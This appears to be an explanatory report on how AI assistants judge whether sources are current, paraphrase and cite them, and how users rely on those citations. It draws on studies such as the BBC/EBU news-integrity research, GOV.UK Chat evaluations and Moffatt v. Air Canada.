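The makers of a living guideline keep searching for new evidence and replace individual recommendations when necessary, instead of revising the whole document every few years. How often they search depends on the subject. *What could health technology assessment learn from living clinical practice guidelines?* reports daily searches for living COVID-19 guidelines at the height of the pandemic and searches every three months for living stroke guidelines.

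Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) maintained 26 living guidelines on COVID-19, with weekly searches for evidence. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) tracked the guidelines' 1,182 recommendations until August 2022. The recommendations lasted a median of 739 days before NICE changed or withdrew them, but those about drugs lasted a median of 335 days. An earlier study put the median life of a whole NICE guideline at 60 months. A single date on a long guideline can therefore hide large differences in how current its parts are, and the advice on drugs is the first to check.

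NICE published a change an average of 29 days after the event that prompted it. It changed or withdrew recommendations at a rate of about 0.00155 per recommendation per day. Multiplying the two shows that at any moment about 4.5% of the recommendations were waiting for a change that NICE already knew it might need. Some of those changes were only editorial, so the share with outdated medical advice was probably smaller, not counting advice outdated by new evidence that NICE hadn't yet noticed.

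Other publishers have found this pace hard to keep up. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) found that 13 of Cochrane's 25 living reviews on COVID-19 had never been updated by June 2023. The 16 reviews checked for missing evidence had dealt with 118 trials and left out another 119 that might have qualified. Funding had run out, editors were slow and review authors had returned to their normal jobs. Several of these authors believed that their conclusions still held but had no way to tell readers so.

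The problem goes beyond COVID-19. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* (Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 76 living reviews. Of those with a planned schedule, 42% had gone more than three times the planned interval without an update, and none of the 76 carried a notice that its authors had stopped maintaining it. An assistant should therefore check when a living review was last updated instead of assuming from the label that it is current.

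### What a source should show

These failures suggest what a page needs to display before an assistant can safely defer to it.

| What the page shows | What it allows an assistant to work out | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Who is responsible for replacing the text | An abandoned copy looks as good as the original |
| Effective date, and end date if known | Whether the text covers the day the user is asking about | The assistant has to guess from the publication date |
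| Superseded notice, with a link to the replacement | That the text has expired, and where the new one is | Old advice looks valid |
| Version number and list of changes | Whether a newer version exists and what is different | A corrected typo looks like a new rule |
| Date of the last check | Whether an unchanged text is stable or neglected | A reader can't tell the two apart |

The evidence is strongest for the superseded notice, because the large models in the test by Ahmed and colleagues switched answers almost every time once they had an end date. The notice has to appear on the old page as well as the new one, because a search may lead to the old page. An owner can't add a notice to copies on other sites, but if they know in advance when a rule will end or when the next review is due, they can put that date in the text from the start so that every copy includes it.

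### What an assistant should check

An assistant can use the same marks in four checks.

1. Does the page come from the body that sets the fact or is responsible for publishing it? If it is a copy or a summary, the assistant should look for the original.
2. Does the text apply to the date or version the user means? Someone querying a payment from March 2026 needs the passport fee from that month, so the newest page isn't always the right one.
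3. Has anything replaced it? The answer may be in a notice or a change log. If the page has neither, one more search of the owner's site may turn up a newer version.
4. Does it contradict the model's memory? If the page is older than the model's training cutoff, the memory may be the newer of the two, and the assistant should search again before giving it up. If the page took effect after the cutoff, the page is more likely to be right.

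Anyone can also publish a web page with a false owner and date to mislead assistants, so the first check should use the site's address as well as what the page displays.

Suppose a search for the passport fee returns £94.50 from a travel blog, £82.50 from a 2023 government news story and £102 from the GOV.UK fee table. The blog fails the first check. The news story comes from the government, but it is old and the fee has risen every year since, so there is reason to look for a newer source. The fee table has the right owner. It doesn't give a start date, but the government's announcement of the new fee does. A developer can use that date to tell the model when the old fee ended: "£94.50 applied until 7 April 2026." The assistant can then tell the user that the online fee has been £102 since 8 April 2026. If the user rereads that answer a year later, the date will be a reason to check the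 fee again.

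## How accurate is an assistant's paraphrase of a source it cites?

An assistant can find the right page and still misreport it. In tests from 2026, leading assistants seldom linked to pages that don't exist. More often, they cited a real page that supported only part of the answer, or left out a condition that decides whether a rule applies to the user.

### Four citation faults

Suppose an online shop publishes this refund policy:

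"You can return an unopened item within 30 days of delivery for a full refund. We may refund opened items. We pay refunds to the card you used, usually within five working days."

An assistant could go wrong in four ways when it cites this policy.

| Fault | What the assistant tells the user | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | "You have 30 days to return an unopened item", with a link to a page the shop never had | The claim is true, but the link leads nowhere |
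| Unsupported claim | "Return postage is free" | The policy doesn't mention postage |
| Overstated claim | "The shop refunds opened items" | The shop promises only that it may |
| Dropped condition | "You can return an item within 30 days for a full refund" | The item must also be unopened |

A program can often catch an invented source by trying the link. The other faults are harder to catch because someone has to read the page. A dropped condition is especially easy to miss, since everything left in the answer also appears on the page.

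An assistant can often leave details out of a paraphrase and still be accurate, but leaving out a condition broadens the claim and may make it false. If a shop's policy says that refunds go to the user's card within five days, the assistant can correctly report just that they go to the card. But suppose the policy also says that the shop gives a full refund if the item is unopened and the user returns it within 30 days. If the assistant leaves out the requirement that the item be unopened, it promises a full refund on opened items too, which the policy doesn't support.

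### How often does the cited page support the claim?

Amani and colleagues, who studied when assistants search in real conversations, also checked the assistants' citations. They split each response into single claims and had a language model judge whether the text of the cited pages supported each one. In a sample, human annotators agreed with 93% of the model's judgments.

Only 1% to 2% of the links were invented, but the links placed directly after a claim supported 30% to 46% of all claims, depending on the assistant. Links elsewhere in the response supported some of the rest. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, a further 14% to 53% of claims matched only pages that the search had returned but the assistant hadn't cited. At least 15% to 20% matched none of the pages.

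A claim taken from an uncited page may well be true, but a user who follows the links won't find it. In the ChatGPT conversations, claims from uncited pages scored 3.33 for factual accuracy, close to the 3.47 for claims that the adjacent link supported. Claims that matched no page, which probably came from parametric memory, scored 2.84. A user can't tell these apart from the rest because they appear in the same paragraphs as cited claims.

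*OpenBioRQ* (2026) gave models unsolved questions in biomedicine and checked the papers the models cited, distinguishing full from partial support. The table covers only citations that led to a real paper or record, and its ratings come from one of the two models that served as judges.

| Model | Real citations | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
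| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41% | 46% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4% | 39% | 57% |

For DeepSeek and Qwen, partial support was the most common result. The judges read only each paper's title and abstract, so they would have missed any support in the body of the paper. The second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, was also more lenient with these two models and found that 8% and 13% of their citations failed to support the claim. Answering unsolved questions is also much harder than restating a fee table, because no paper contains the full answer.

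### Answers about the news

The main measurement for news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In late May and early June 2025, 22 organisations in 18 countries put 30 questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. With each question, they asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 responses.

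They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the responses, and a significant problem with sourcing in 31%. The sourcing figure includes not only claims that the cited page didn't support, but also responses with no source and statements about sources that nobody could verify. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its responses, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 18%.

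Some of the errors were plain misreadings. Gemini cited a White House page for its claim that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items". According to that page, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. ChatGPT reported that police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared a man of the crime, but in the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while his appeal was still under way. The journalists knew their own organisations' reporting well, which helped them spot such errors but may also have made them strict.

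These results describe products that are now well over a year old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and assistants were already improving then. In the BBC's part of the research, the share of responses with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later, though the methods differed slightly. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the broadcasters were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but they don't appear to have published another international round.

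More recently, the company Forum AI studied chatbots' answers about the news in May 2026. It concluded that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain hidden errors, as The Star reported in *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). This is weaker evidence than the broadcasters' published ratings because it is the company's summary of its own study.

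### Checking claims against research papers

*PaperAsk* (Wu, Liu et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash through their public web interfaces. In one task, an assistant received links to several papers and one claim about each, such as that the paper proposes a certain scaling law. The assistant had to decide whether each paper supported its claim. GPT-5 failed 12% of the queries with three papers and 72% of those with ten.

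The rise looks steeper than it is, because one wrong verdict was enough to fail a whole query. If GPT-5 judges each claim correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all n claims in a query right with probability

p^n

With three papers, GPT-5 passed 88% of queries, so p, its chance of judging a single claim correctly, is the cube root of 0.88, or about 0.96. At the same accuracy per claim, it would have failed about 35% of the ten-paper queries. The table gives the error rate per claim for each number of papers, calculated in the same way.

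| Papers in the query | Queries GPT-5 failed | Implied error rate per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 45% | 11% |
| 10 | 72% | 12% |

By this estimate, errors per claim roughly tripled and failed queries increased sixfold. Some of the failures may have been refusals, because GPT-5 tended to decline when it had too much material, whereas Gemini tended to make something up.

Most of the failures seem to have come from retrieval. Wu and colleagues found that the assistants often fetched several times as many sources as the user had asked about, and the extra text contained conflicting information. When the researchers bypassed the web interface and gave the same models the full text of the papers, the failure rate dropped from 12–18% to 1–3%. Another task included copying the last sentence of a paper's introduction, and assistants often returned text from the abstract instead. An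 assistant may therefore link to a document without having read the relevant part.

A test of newer models also suggests that they report documents fairly well when given them. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave 102 articles to three tools running GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 and had each tool write a synthesis. The articles all mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern behind severe storms in western Europe. Two experts, who didn't know which tool had written which text, found the syntheses largely accurate but not very insightful. One expert had led a published review of the same articles, so he was well placed to notice mistakes.

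The tools were much worse at judging how relevant an article was to the subject. All three recognised the 18 articles that dealt with the Spanish plume in substance, but they also counted 34 to 66 of the 84 passing mentions (40% to 79%) as substantive. An assistant that makes this mistake may cite a paper that uses a term once as if it were evidence about the subject.

None of the studies in this section covers newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1.

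### What summaries leave out

Every sentence in a summary of several pages can be accurate even if the summary reflects some of the pages much more than others. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured this using 11,000 questions that people typed into Google around 2018. They collected answers from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, and from GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, both with and without web search.

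For a sample of 1,100 questions per system, they split each summary into single factual statements. A language model then estimated the probability that some passage in each cited source supported each statement. The average of these probabilities is the source's score, p. With K sources whose average score is p̄, the unevenness of the summary is

(1/K) × (|p₁ − p̄| + |p₂ − p̄| + … + |p_K − p̄|)

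If three sources score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, for example, the average is 0.5 and the unevenness is 0.4/3, or about 0.13. A summary that draws equally on all its sources has an unevenness of 0.

The average source score was 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini with search and 0.45 for AI Overviews. These scores are not accuracy rates, because if one source supports the first half of a summary and another supports the second half, each scores about 0.5 even though every statement has support. The average unevenness was 0.16 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.18 for AI Overviews, and the difference between the systems disappeared when Huang and colleagues compared only questions that both had answered.

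Government pages scored about 4 percentage points below the average of the sources cited with them, while Wikipedia scored 3 to 5 points above it. When an assistant cites an official page and a Wikipedia article together, its summary may therefore draw slightly more on the Wikipedia article. Short pages scored 13 to 18 points below average, but most of that gap is probably an artefact, because a long page has more passages that could match a statement. The gap mostly disappeared when the researchers averaged over all of a source's passages instead of taking the best match.

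Huang and colleagues also counted tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". These made up 2.5% of the words in GPT-4o-mini's answers from memory, 1.5% in its answers with search and 1.0% in AI Overviews. The researchers conclude that search removes caution while preserving confidence. It is doubtful that search preserves confidence, since words such as "always" and "never" also became rarer, by 30% and 50%. The researchers compared the search-based answers with answers from memory, not with the cited pages, so the results don't show that the summaries dropped caveats from those pages.

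In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries written by ten models with the original scientific texts to check whether the summaries drew broader conclusions. For example, a summary might change "the drug helped patients in this trial" to "the drug helps patients", the same kind of overstatement as in the refund example. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, and most models did so even when the researchers asked for accuracy. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. All ten models date from early 2025 or before.

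Chatbots also drop conditions when they answer questions about public rules. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions for ten weeks. Many of the answers were reliable, but its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, describes several models giving a single answer for the whole UK where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Someone in Scotland might therefore have followed a real rule that applies only in England.

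### GOV.UK Chat

An assistant should make fewer of these mistakes if it can use only maintained official pages. GOV.UK Chat, which the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) runs on Anthropic's Claude models, is a good test of this. It draws its answers from about 80,000 pages of GOV.UK guidance and links to the pages it used.

Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how it works.

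1. A filter uses information about each page, such as its type, to favour authoritative and current guidance.
2. The system splits pages into sections and keeps the headings above each one.
3. When a user asks a question, a search finds sections with a similar meaning and then moves current and relevant ones up the list.
4. The model writes an answer from those sections only. If GOV.UK covers just part of the question, it gives a partial answer.
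5. A separate check examines the answer before the user sees it.

A paraphrase is more likely to preserve a source's conditions if it keeps the headings. On a UK page about fees, the heading "If you live abroad" may be the only sign that the amounts below it don't apply to UK residents.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) scores GOV.UK Chat's answers separately for whether they stick to the retrieved pages, whether the facts are right and whether any necessary detail is missing. An answer that drops a condition could pass the first two tests and fail the third. In *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), GDS reports that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools score the answers, and an answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers that failed covered only part of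 the question.

The system also answers 88% of the questions that fall within its scope. If the 90% applies to the answers it gives, out of 100 such questions it answers about 79 accurately and 9 with some fault, and leaves 12 unanswered. GDS, which was testing its own product, adds that GOV.UK Chat does better on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, but gives no figures for them in the post.

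A much smaller independent test had less favourable results. In May 2026, LITRG, a British group that helps people on low incomes with tax, asked GOV.UK Chat common tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes some good answers, including a full and correct one about whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return. But the chatbot also told a user planning to give their sister a house that no capital gains tax would be due. Such a gift can be taxable, because the law generally treats it as a sale at market value.

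Another answer left out a condition. LITRG asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to pay back their winter fuel payment, and the chatbot replied "No". The £35,000 threshold applies to total taxable income, so a pensioner who also earns £3,000 in rent would be over it. The chatbot then suggested checking the threshold and linked to the right page, but a pensioner with that extra income who read only the first line would have got a wrong answer, even though the source was official and up to date. LITRG suspects that accuracy on tax is below 90%, but accepts that its sample was small.

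GOV.UK Chat became available to users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 and officially launched on 14 May. In the first few weeks, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions, according to *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service [GDS], 2026). The app had 563,000 registered users at the launch (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026). The chatbot was not yet on the GOV.UK website then, though GDS planned to start testing ways to add it later in the year. In August, GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called it experimental.

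### Should an assistant quote or paraphrase?

Quoting a source should prevent overstated claims, because it keeps the source's own "may" and "usually", but a quotation can still drop conditions. "Within 30 days of delivery for a full refund" quotes a shop's policy word for word but leaves out the requirement that the item be unopened. Quoting the policy in full avoids this, but the user then has to work out which part applies to them. A paraphrase can answer the user more directly than any sentence in the policy. For example, an assistant could tell someone who has already opened the box, "Because you've opened it, the shop doesn't have to refund you, but it may choose to."

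*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) measures this trade-off with GPT-4 and defines five kinds of answer by how the text relates to the passages it cites.

| Kind of answer | Relation to the source |
|---|---|
| Extract | Consists only of passages from the source |
| Quoted | Joins exact quotations with a few linking words |
| Paraphrased | Gives the same information in new words |
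| Entailed | May leave information out but adds none |
| Abstractive | May add information that the source doesn't contain |

"Return an unopened item within 30 days and you'll get all your money back" is a paraphrase of the first sentence of the refund policy. "Refunds go to the card you used" is entailed by the policy. An answer that drops a condition belongs in the last row, since it makes a promise the shop never made. It may look entailed because it is shorter than the source.

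The researchers had people rate answers to ordinary web searches, medical questions, requests for simpler language and questions that required several steps of reasoning. As answers moved further from the source's wording, their perceived usefulness rose by up to 200%, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by up to 50% and people took up to three times as long to check the citations.

These figures are the largest differences, and a careful paraphrase probably loses less accuracy than they suggest. The researchers told GPT-4 to add information in the freest kind of answer, so more unsupported claims were to be expected. GPT-4 is also several generations old. But the experiment used the same source passages for all five kinds of answer, so it is better evidence about the effect of wording than a comparison between different products would be.

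Quotation marks don't guarantee that the words are exact. The EBU and BBC's news study found significant quotation errors in 12% of the 1,053 responses that contained quotations, ranging from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini. Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks. *VetScore* (2026) tested newer models on veterinary questions and compared the excerpts they gave with the cited sources. Mistral Small did worst, with about 23% of its excerpts paraphrased and more than 14% at least partly made up. GPT-5.4 often shortened its excerpts with ellipses, which can be fair but can also remove a condition.

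A program can check a quotation more easily than a paraphrase. Worledge and colleagues automatically matched the quotations in GPT-4's answers to the source text, and a developer could do the same before an answer reaches the user. A match proves only that the words are in the source, so someone still has to judge whether they answer the question and whether a nearby sentence limits them. The earlier tests in which GPT-5.2 copied sentences from a passage suggest that quoting also makes the model's memory less likely to interfere.

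When a rule has conditions, an assistant can paraphrase the part that applies to the user and quote the words that decide the case. Its answer to the pensioner could begin, "It depends on your total taxable income, not just your pension. If the total is over £35,000, you may have to pay it back." It would then quote the threshold rule from GOV.UK and link to it. Because the condition comes first, even someone who reads only one line will know that the answer doesn't depend on the pension alone.

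## Do people open the sources an assistant cites?

On 11 November 2022, after a grandmother's death in Ontario, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. A chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could still get the airline's reduced bereavement fare if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to an Air Canada page with the actual policy, which didn't allow requests after the trip. Moffatt booked flights there and back at full price and applied for the reduction within a week, but didn't get it.

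The dispute went to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the website. The tribunal rejected both arguments, holding that a company is responsible for everything on its website, including a chatbot's replies. It said Air Canada hadn't explained why customers should trust the linked page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of the site against another. It therefore found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot and that the airline had been negligent.

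By the tribunal's count, Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for the two flights and would have paid $979.48 at the bereavement rate, including taxes and charges. It ordered Air Canada to pay the difference of $650.88, plus $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, for a total of $812.02. (The two fares listed in the decision actually add up to $1,640.36, so the award looks $10 too low.)

The ruling rests on a company's duty to its own customers, so it doesn't settle who is liable when a general assistant such as ChatGPT misstates another company's rule. But the tribunal was realistic about how people behave, because most don't open the link.

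### How often people click

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on the browsing records of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary above its search results, people clicked a link in the summary in 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits with a summary and 16% of visits without one.

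The 1% is approximate because Pew counted only the first three links in each summary and collected the summaries a few weeks after the searches. The gap between 8% and 15% probably overstates the effect of the summaries. Google showed a summary for 53% of searches with ten or more words but 8% of searches with one or two. Someone who types just the name of a website usually wants to go there and will click its link regardless of what else is on the page.

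People click more when they have a reason to be careful. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 12% for clicking on references and 22% for hovering over them, which can bring up a preview. The students were still mostly satisfied with the answers. Twelve people are too few to rank the assistants, but they opened few sources even though they had been asked to look for errors.

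Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, recorded higher rates in two studies of factual questions. In one, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud to a researcher. In the other, 308 people worked alone online.

| Setting | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Everyday Google searches with an AI summary (Pew Research Center) | 1% |
| Students judging ChatGPT's accuracy (Ouyang and Narechania) | About 12% |
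| Online experiment (Kim and colleagues) | 26% |
| Thinking aloud to a researcher (Kim and colleagues) | 64% |

The products and tasks also differ, so the setting can't explain the whole range. Still, people probably check sources less often at home than in the laboratory.

Self-reports give a more favorable picture than browsing records. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. About 95% said they checked answers at least some of the time, and reviewing the chatbot's sources was one of the most common methods. This is compatible with the browsing records, since a person who opens one source in fifty does check some of the time. One person interviewed for the paper would skip the sources when in a rush because reading them is extra work.

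### Does opening the source help?

In the online experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants answered eight difficult questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question they saw an answer from a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. Half of the answers came with links to three real pages, most of them accurate. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened at least one whenever links appeared.

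When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Those who opened a source also spent about twice as long on the question, 2.1 minutes compared with 1.1.

Participants also didn't know when to check. When Theta gave a bare answer with links, they clicked 28% of the time, whether the answer was right or wrong. Users can't tell that an answer needs checking if it reads well.

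Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, found a larger difference between people who checked and people who didn't. They asked 917 participants questions about YouTube videos and gave most of them a chat assistant. For one group, they secretly made the assistant give plausible false answers in the last round. That group's accuracy was lower than that of people with no assistant, by 5 to 9 percentage points among those who had watched the relevant part of the video and by 29 to 32 points among those who hadn't. Average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5.

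In both experiments, people chose whether to check, and those who did may have been more careful in general, which could explain some of the difference. But the false answers did so much damage among people who skipped the video that carefulness is unlikely to explain all of it.

People who never check also miss the chance to learn how reliable an assistant is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with an assistant. On the first four questions, some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always argued for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the reliable assistant 38%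 of the time and the unreliable one 48%, and the assistant's record made no reliable difference.

People discover some wrong answers to everyday questions sooner than others. Someone who expects an old passport fee will see the current one on the payment page, but Moffatt found out about the bereavement rule only after paying for both flights.

### Why citations raise trust in wrong answers

A citation can make an answer more convincing to people who never open it. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this on 4,927 Americans with answers from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as inflation and vaccination. Some participants saw the answers without references, and others saw them with references, some of which were valid and some broken or invented.

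References raised people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and invalid references did so as much as valid ones. The increase was statistically clear in only three of the nine subject areas when each was analyzed separately. People who saw references also clicked more and spent longer on the results, so the links encouraged some checking.

Kim and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, because links made their participants less likely to accept a wrong answer. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

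| What came with Theta's answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

The two results are compatible. Li and Aral measured how much people trusted an answer, which links can increase just by being there. Kim and colleagues recorded the answer people chose after some of them had opened accurate pages that contradicted Theta. Links can help people avoid errors if they open them and the pages are real and relevant. Unopened links mostly make the answer look better supported, which is especially worrying with cited paraphrases because the linked page often supports only part of the claim.

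Explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike, and adding one to a wrong answer with sources undid most of the sources' benefit. It would be a mistake to conclude that assistants should give bare answers with links, though. Suppose an assistant is right with probability p. Using the exact figures behind the table, the percentage of people who end up with the right answer is

73.4p + 31.8(1 − p) with sources only

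79.9p + 23.1(1 − p) with an explanation and sources

People do equally well with sources only and with sources plus an explanation when p is about 0.57. Above that, they do better with the explanation. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, 74% of people end up with the right answer when they have both, compared with 69% with sources only. This assumes that people would treat a better assistant as they treated Theta, and fewer than half of people could answer these questions unaided. But most assistants are right far more often than Theta was, so an explanation probably helps on balance, even though it makes the remaining errors more persuasive.

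### Can a warning direct people to the right claim?

If people will check only a few answers, a developer could try to point them to the doubtful ones, but simple confidence labels don't do this well. Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were right and others wrong, and most versions of the screenshot included a label, a percentage or some other sign of confidence or sources. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

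Among people who saw a sign of confidence, those given a correct answer rated its accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those given a wrong one rated it at 3.62. Ratings also averaged 3.77 with a high-confidence sign and 3.62 with a low-confidence one. The type of sign could therefore cancel out what little ability people had to spot the error. Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of sign no longer affected their trust. The experiment measured impressions of a picture, so it can't show whether any of the signs would have made people open a source.

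The eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed also disagreed about what confidence means. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that came from the source. One thought a confident assistant had already checked its answer, and a user who believes that has no reason to open a link.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) recorded clicks. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with an assistant's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search the web. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The other groups saw either a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on uncertain words.

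Showing people a score for each step led to the most useful pattern of checking. The study's text and its table give different click rates, but in both, participants opened links nearly twice as often when the assistant was wrong as when it was right, and searched the web about twice as often. However, this group checked less overall, with an average rate for opening links of 32%, against 56% for people who saw no scores. Since half the answers were wrong, the group's rate on wrong answers was roughly 40%, still below the average for people without scores. The scores seem to have helped people choose which answers to check, but also to have made them think they needed to check less.

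| Design | Checking when the assistant was wrong | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Links to sources (Kim and colleagues) | No more clicks than when it was right | Less agreement with wrong answers |
| Explanation (Kim and colleagues) | No more clicks than when it was right | More agreement with all answers |
| Score for the whole answer (Villavicencio and colleagues) | More people said they searched the web, but fewer said they used the links | Less confidence in their own answers |
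| Score for each step (Villavicencio and colleagues) | Nearly twice as many links opened, and twice as many searches | Less checking overall |
| Shaded words (Villavicencio and colleagues) | No clear difference | More agreement with the assistant |

None of the three kinds of marking made people's final answers more accurate. One likely reason is that models are often confident when they are wrong, so the marks miss many errors, such as stale facts. Li and Aral had also tested coloured highlighting of uncertain text, and it reduced trust, clicks and time spent on the results. People apparently took the colours as a reason to doubt the results rather than to look further.

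Showing the evidence in the answer may work better than asking people to find it. Kim and colleagues noticed that three of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Brazil was said to have more than two thirds of South America's population, but the figures given put its share at about half. Participants agreed with these answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. Many people still missed the contradiction, but some caught it without opening a source.

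A short quotation from the source could expose a bad paraphrase in the same way. If Air Canada's chatbot had shown the relevant sentence from the linked page under its reply, Moffatt would have seen that the airline didn't allow the late request the chatbot had told him he could make. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed also preferred excerpts to bare links. None of these experiments tested a quotation that contradicts the answer above it, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

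### What happens to the source?

When people read the answer without opening the link, the source loses a visitor. This matters most for Wikipedia, because volunteers write it and AI systems rely on it heavily. Huang and colleagues studied 11,000 Google questions and found that GPT-4o-mini with search cited Wikipedia in 49% of its answers, more than any other site.

In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views on Wikipedia were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. It blamed generative AI and AI search summaries, according to Pew Research Center. The Foundation argued, as quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*, that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers to improve the articles and fewer donors to pay for them. The articles would then get worse, and so would the answers that assistants base on them.

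The fall in human visits is hard to measure because some bots are designed to look human. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* explains that human visits had seemed to be holding up until the Foundation investigated a surge from Brazil in May 2025 and found that it came from such bots. The 8% fall appeared only after the Foundation improved its detection and recounted. Bots and other automated programs viewed Wikipedia more than 88 billion times in 2025, so a small error in separating them from people can change the trend.

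AI's share of the fall is even harder to determine, because the Foundation also blames social media, and some articles were losing views long before chatbots were popular. *The great decline in Wikipedia pageviews (condensed version)* describes falling views for articles about colours since early 2013 and the most populous countries since 2010, but its figures leave out mobile visits, so some of the missing readers had probably switched to their phones. A later discussion, *Wikipedia pageviews still in decline*, considers search rankings and social media as possible causes. Google has long maintained that AI Overviews don't take clicks from websites, as Thubron notes in *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*.

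A comparison between languages can rule out some of these explanations. Google introduced AI Overviews at different times in different countries, so *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) compares search traffic to English Wikipedia articles with traffic to their German or French versions. A general shift towards social media should affect all three languages, whereas an early effect of the summaries should appear mainly in English. This method will still tend to understate any loss per summary, because many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States, the data combine Google with other search engines, and Google showed summaries for only some searches.

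Visits and volunteers are also less closely linked than the Foundation's argument implies. The number of new volunteers depends on both the number of visits and the share of visitors who start editing. Someone who wants only a date of birth is unlikely to become an editor, and a summary most easily replaces these quick visits. If so, an 8% fall in views would reduce the number of new editors by less than 8%. The reduction would be larger if editors often begin by correcting an error they found while looking up a minor fact.

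Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, depends on its visitors more directly because their questions and answers are its content. A programmer who asks an assistant instead doesn't post the question, so nobody writes a public answer that other programmers and future models could use. This matters most for new software, where no earlier answers exist. As with Wikipedia, a fall in contributions wouldn't by itself prove that AI was responsible, because a mature site has already answered many of the common questions.

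### Could payment replace visits?

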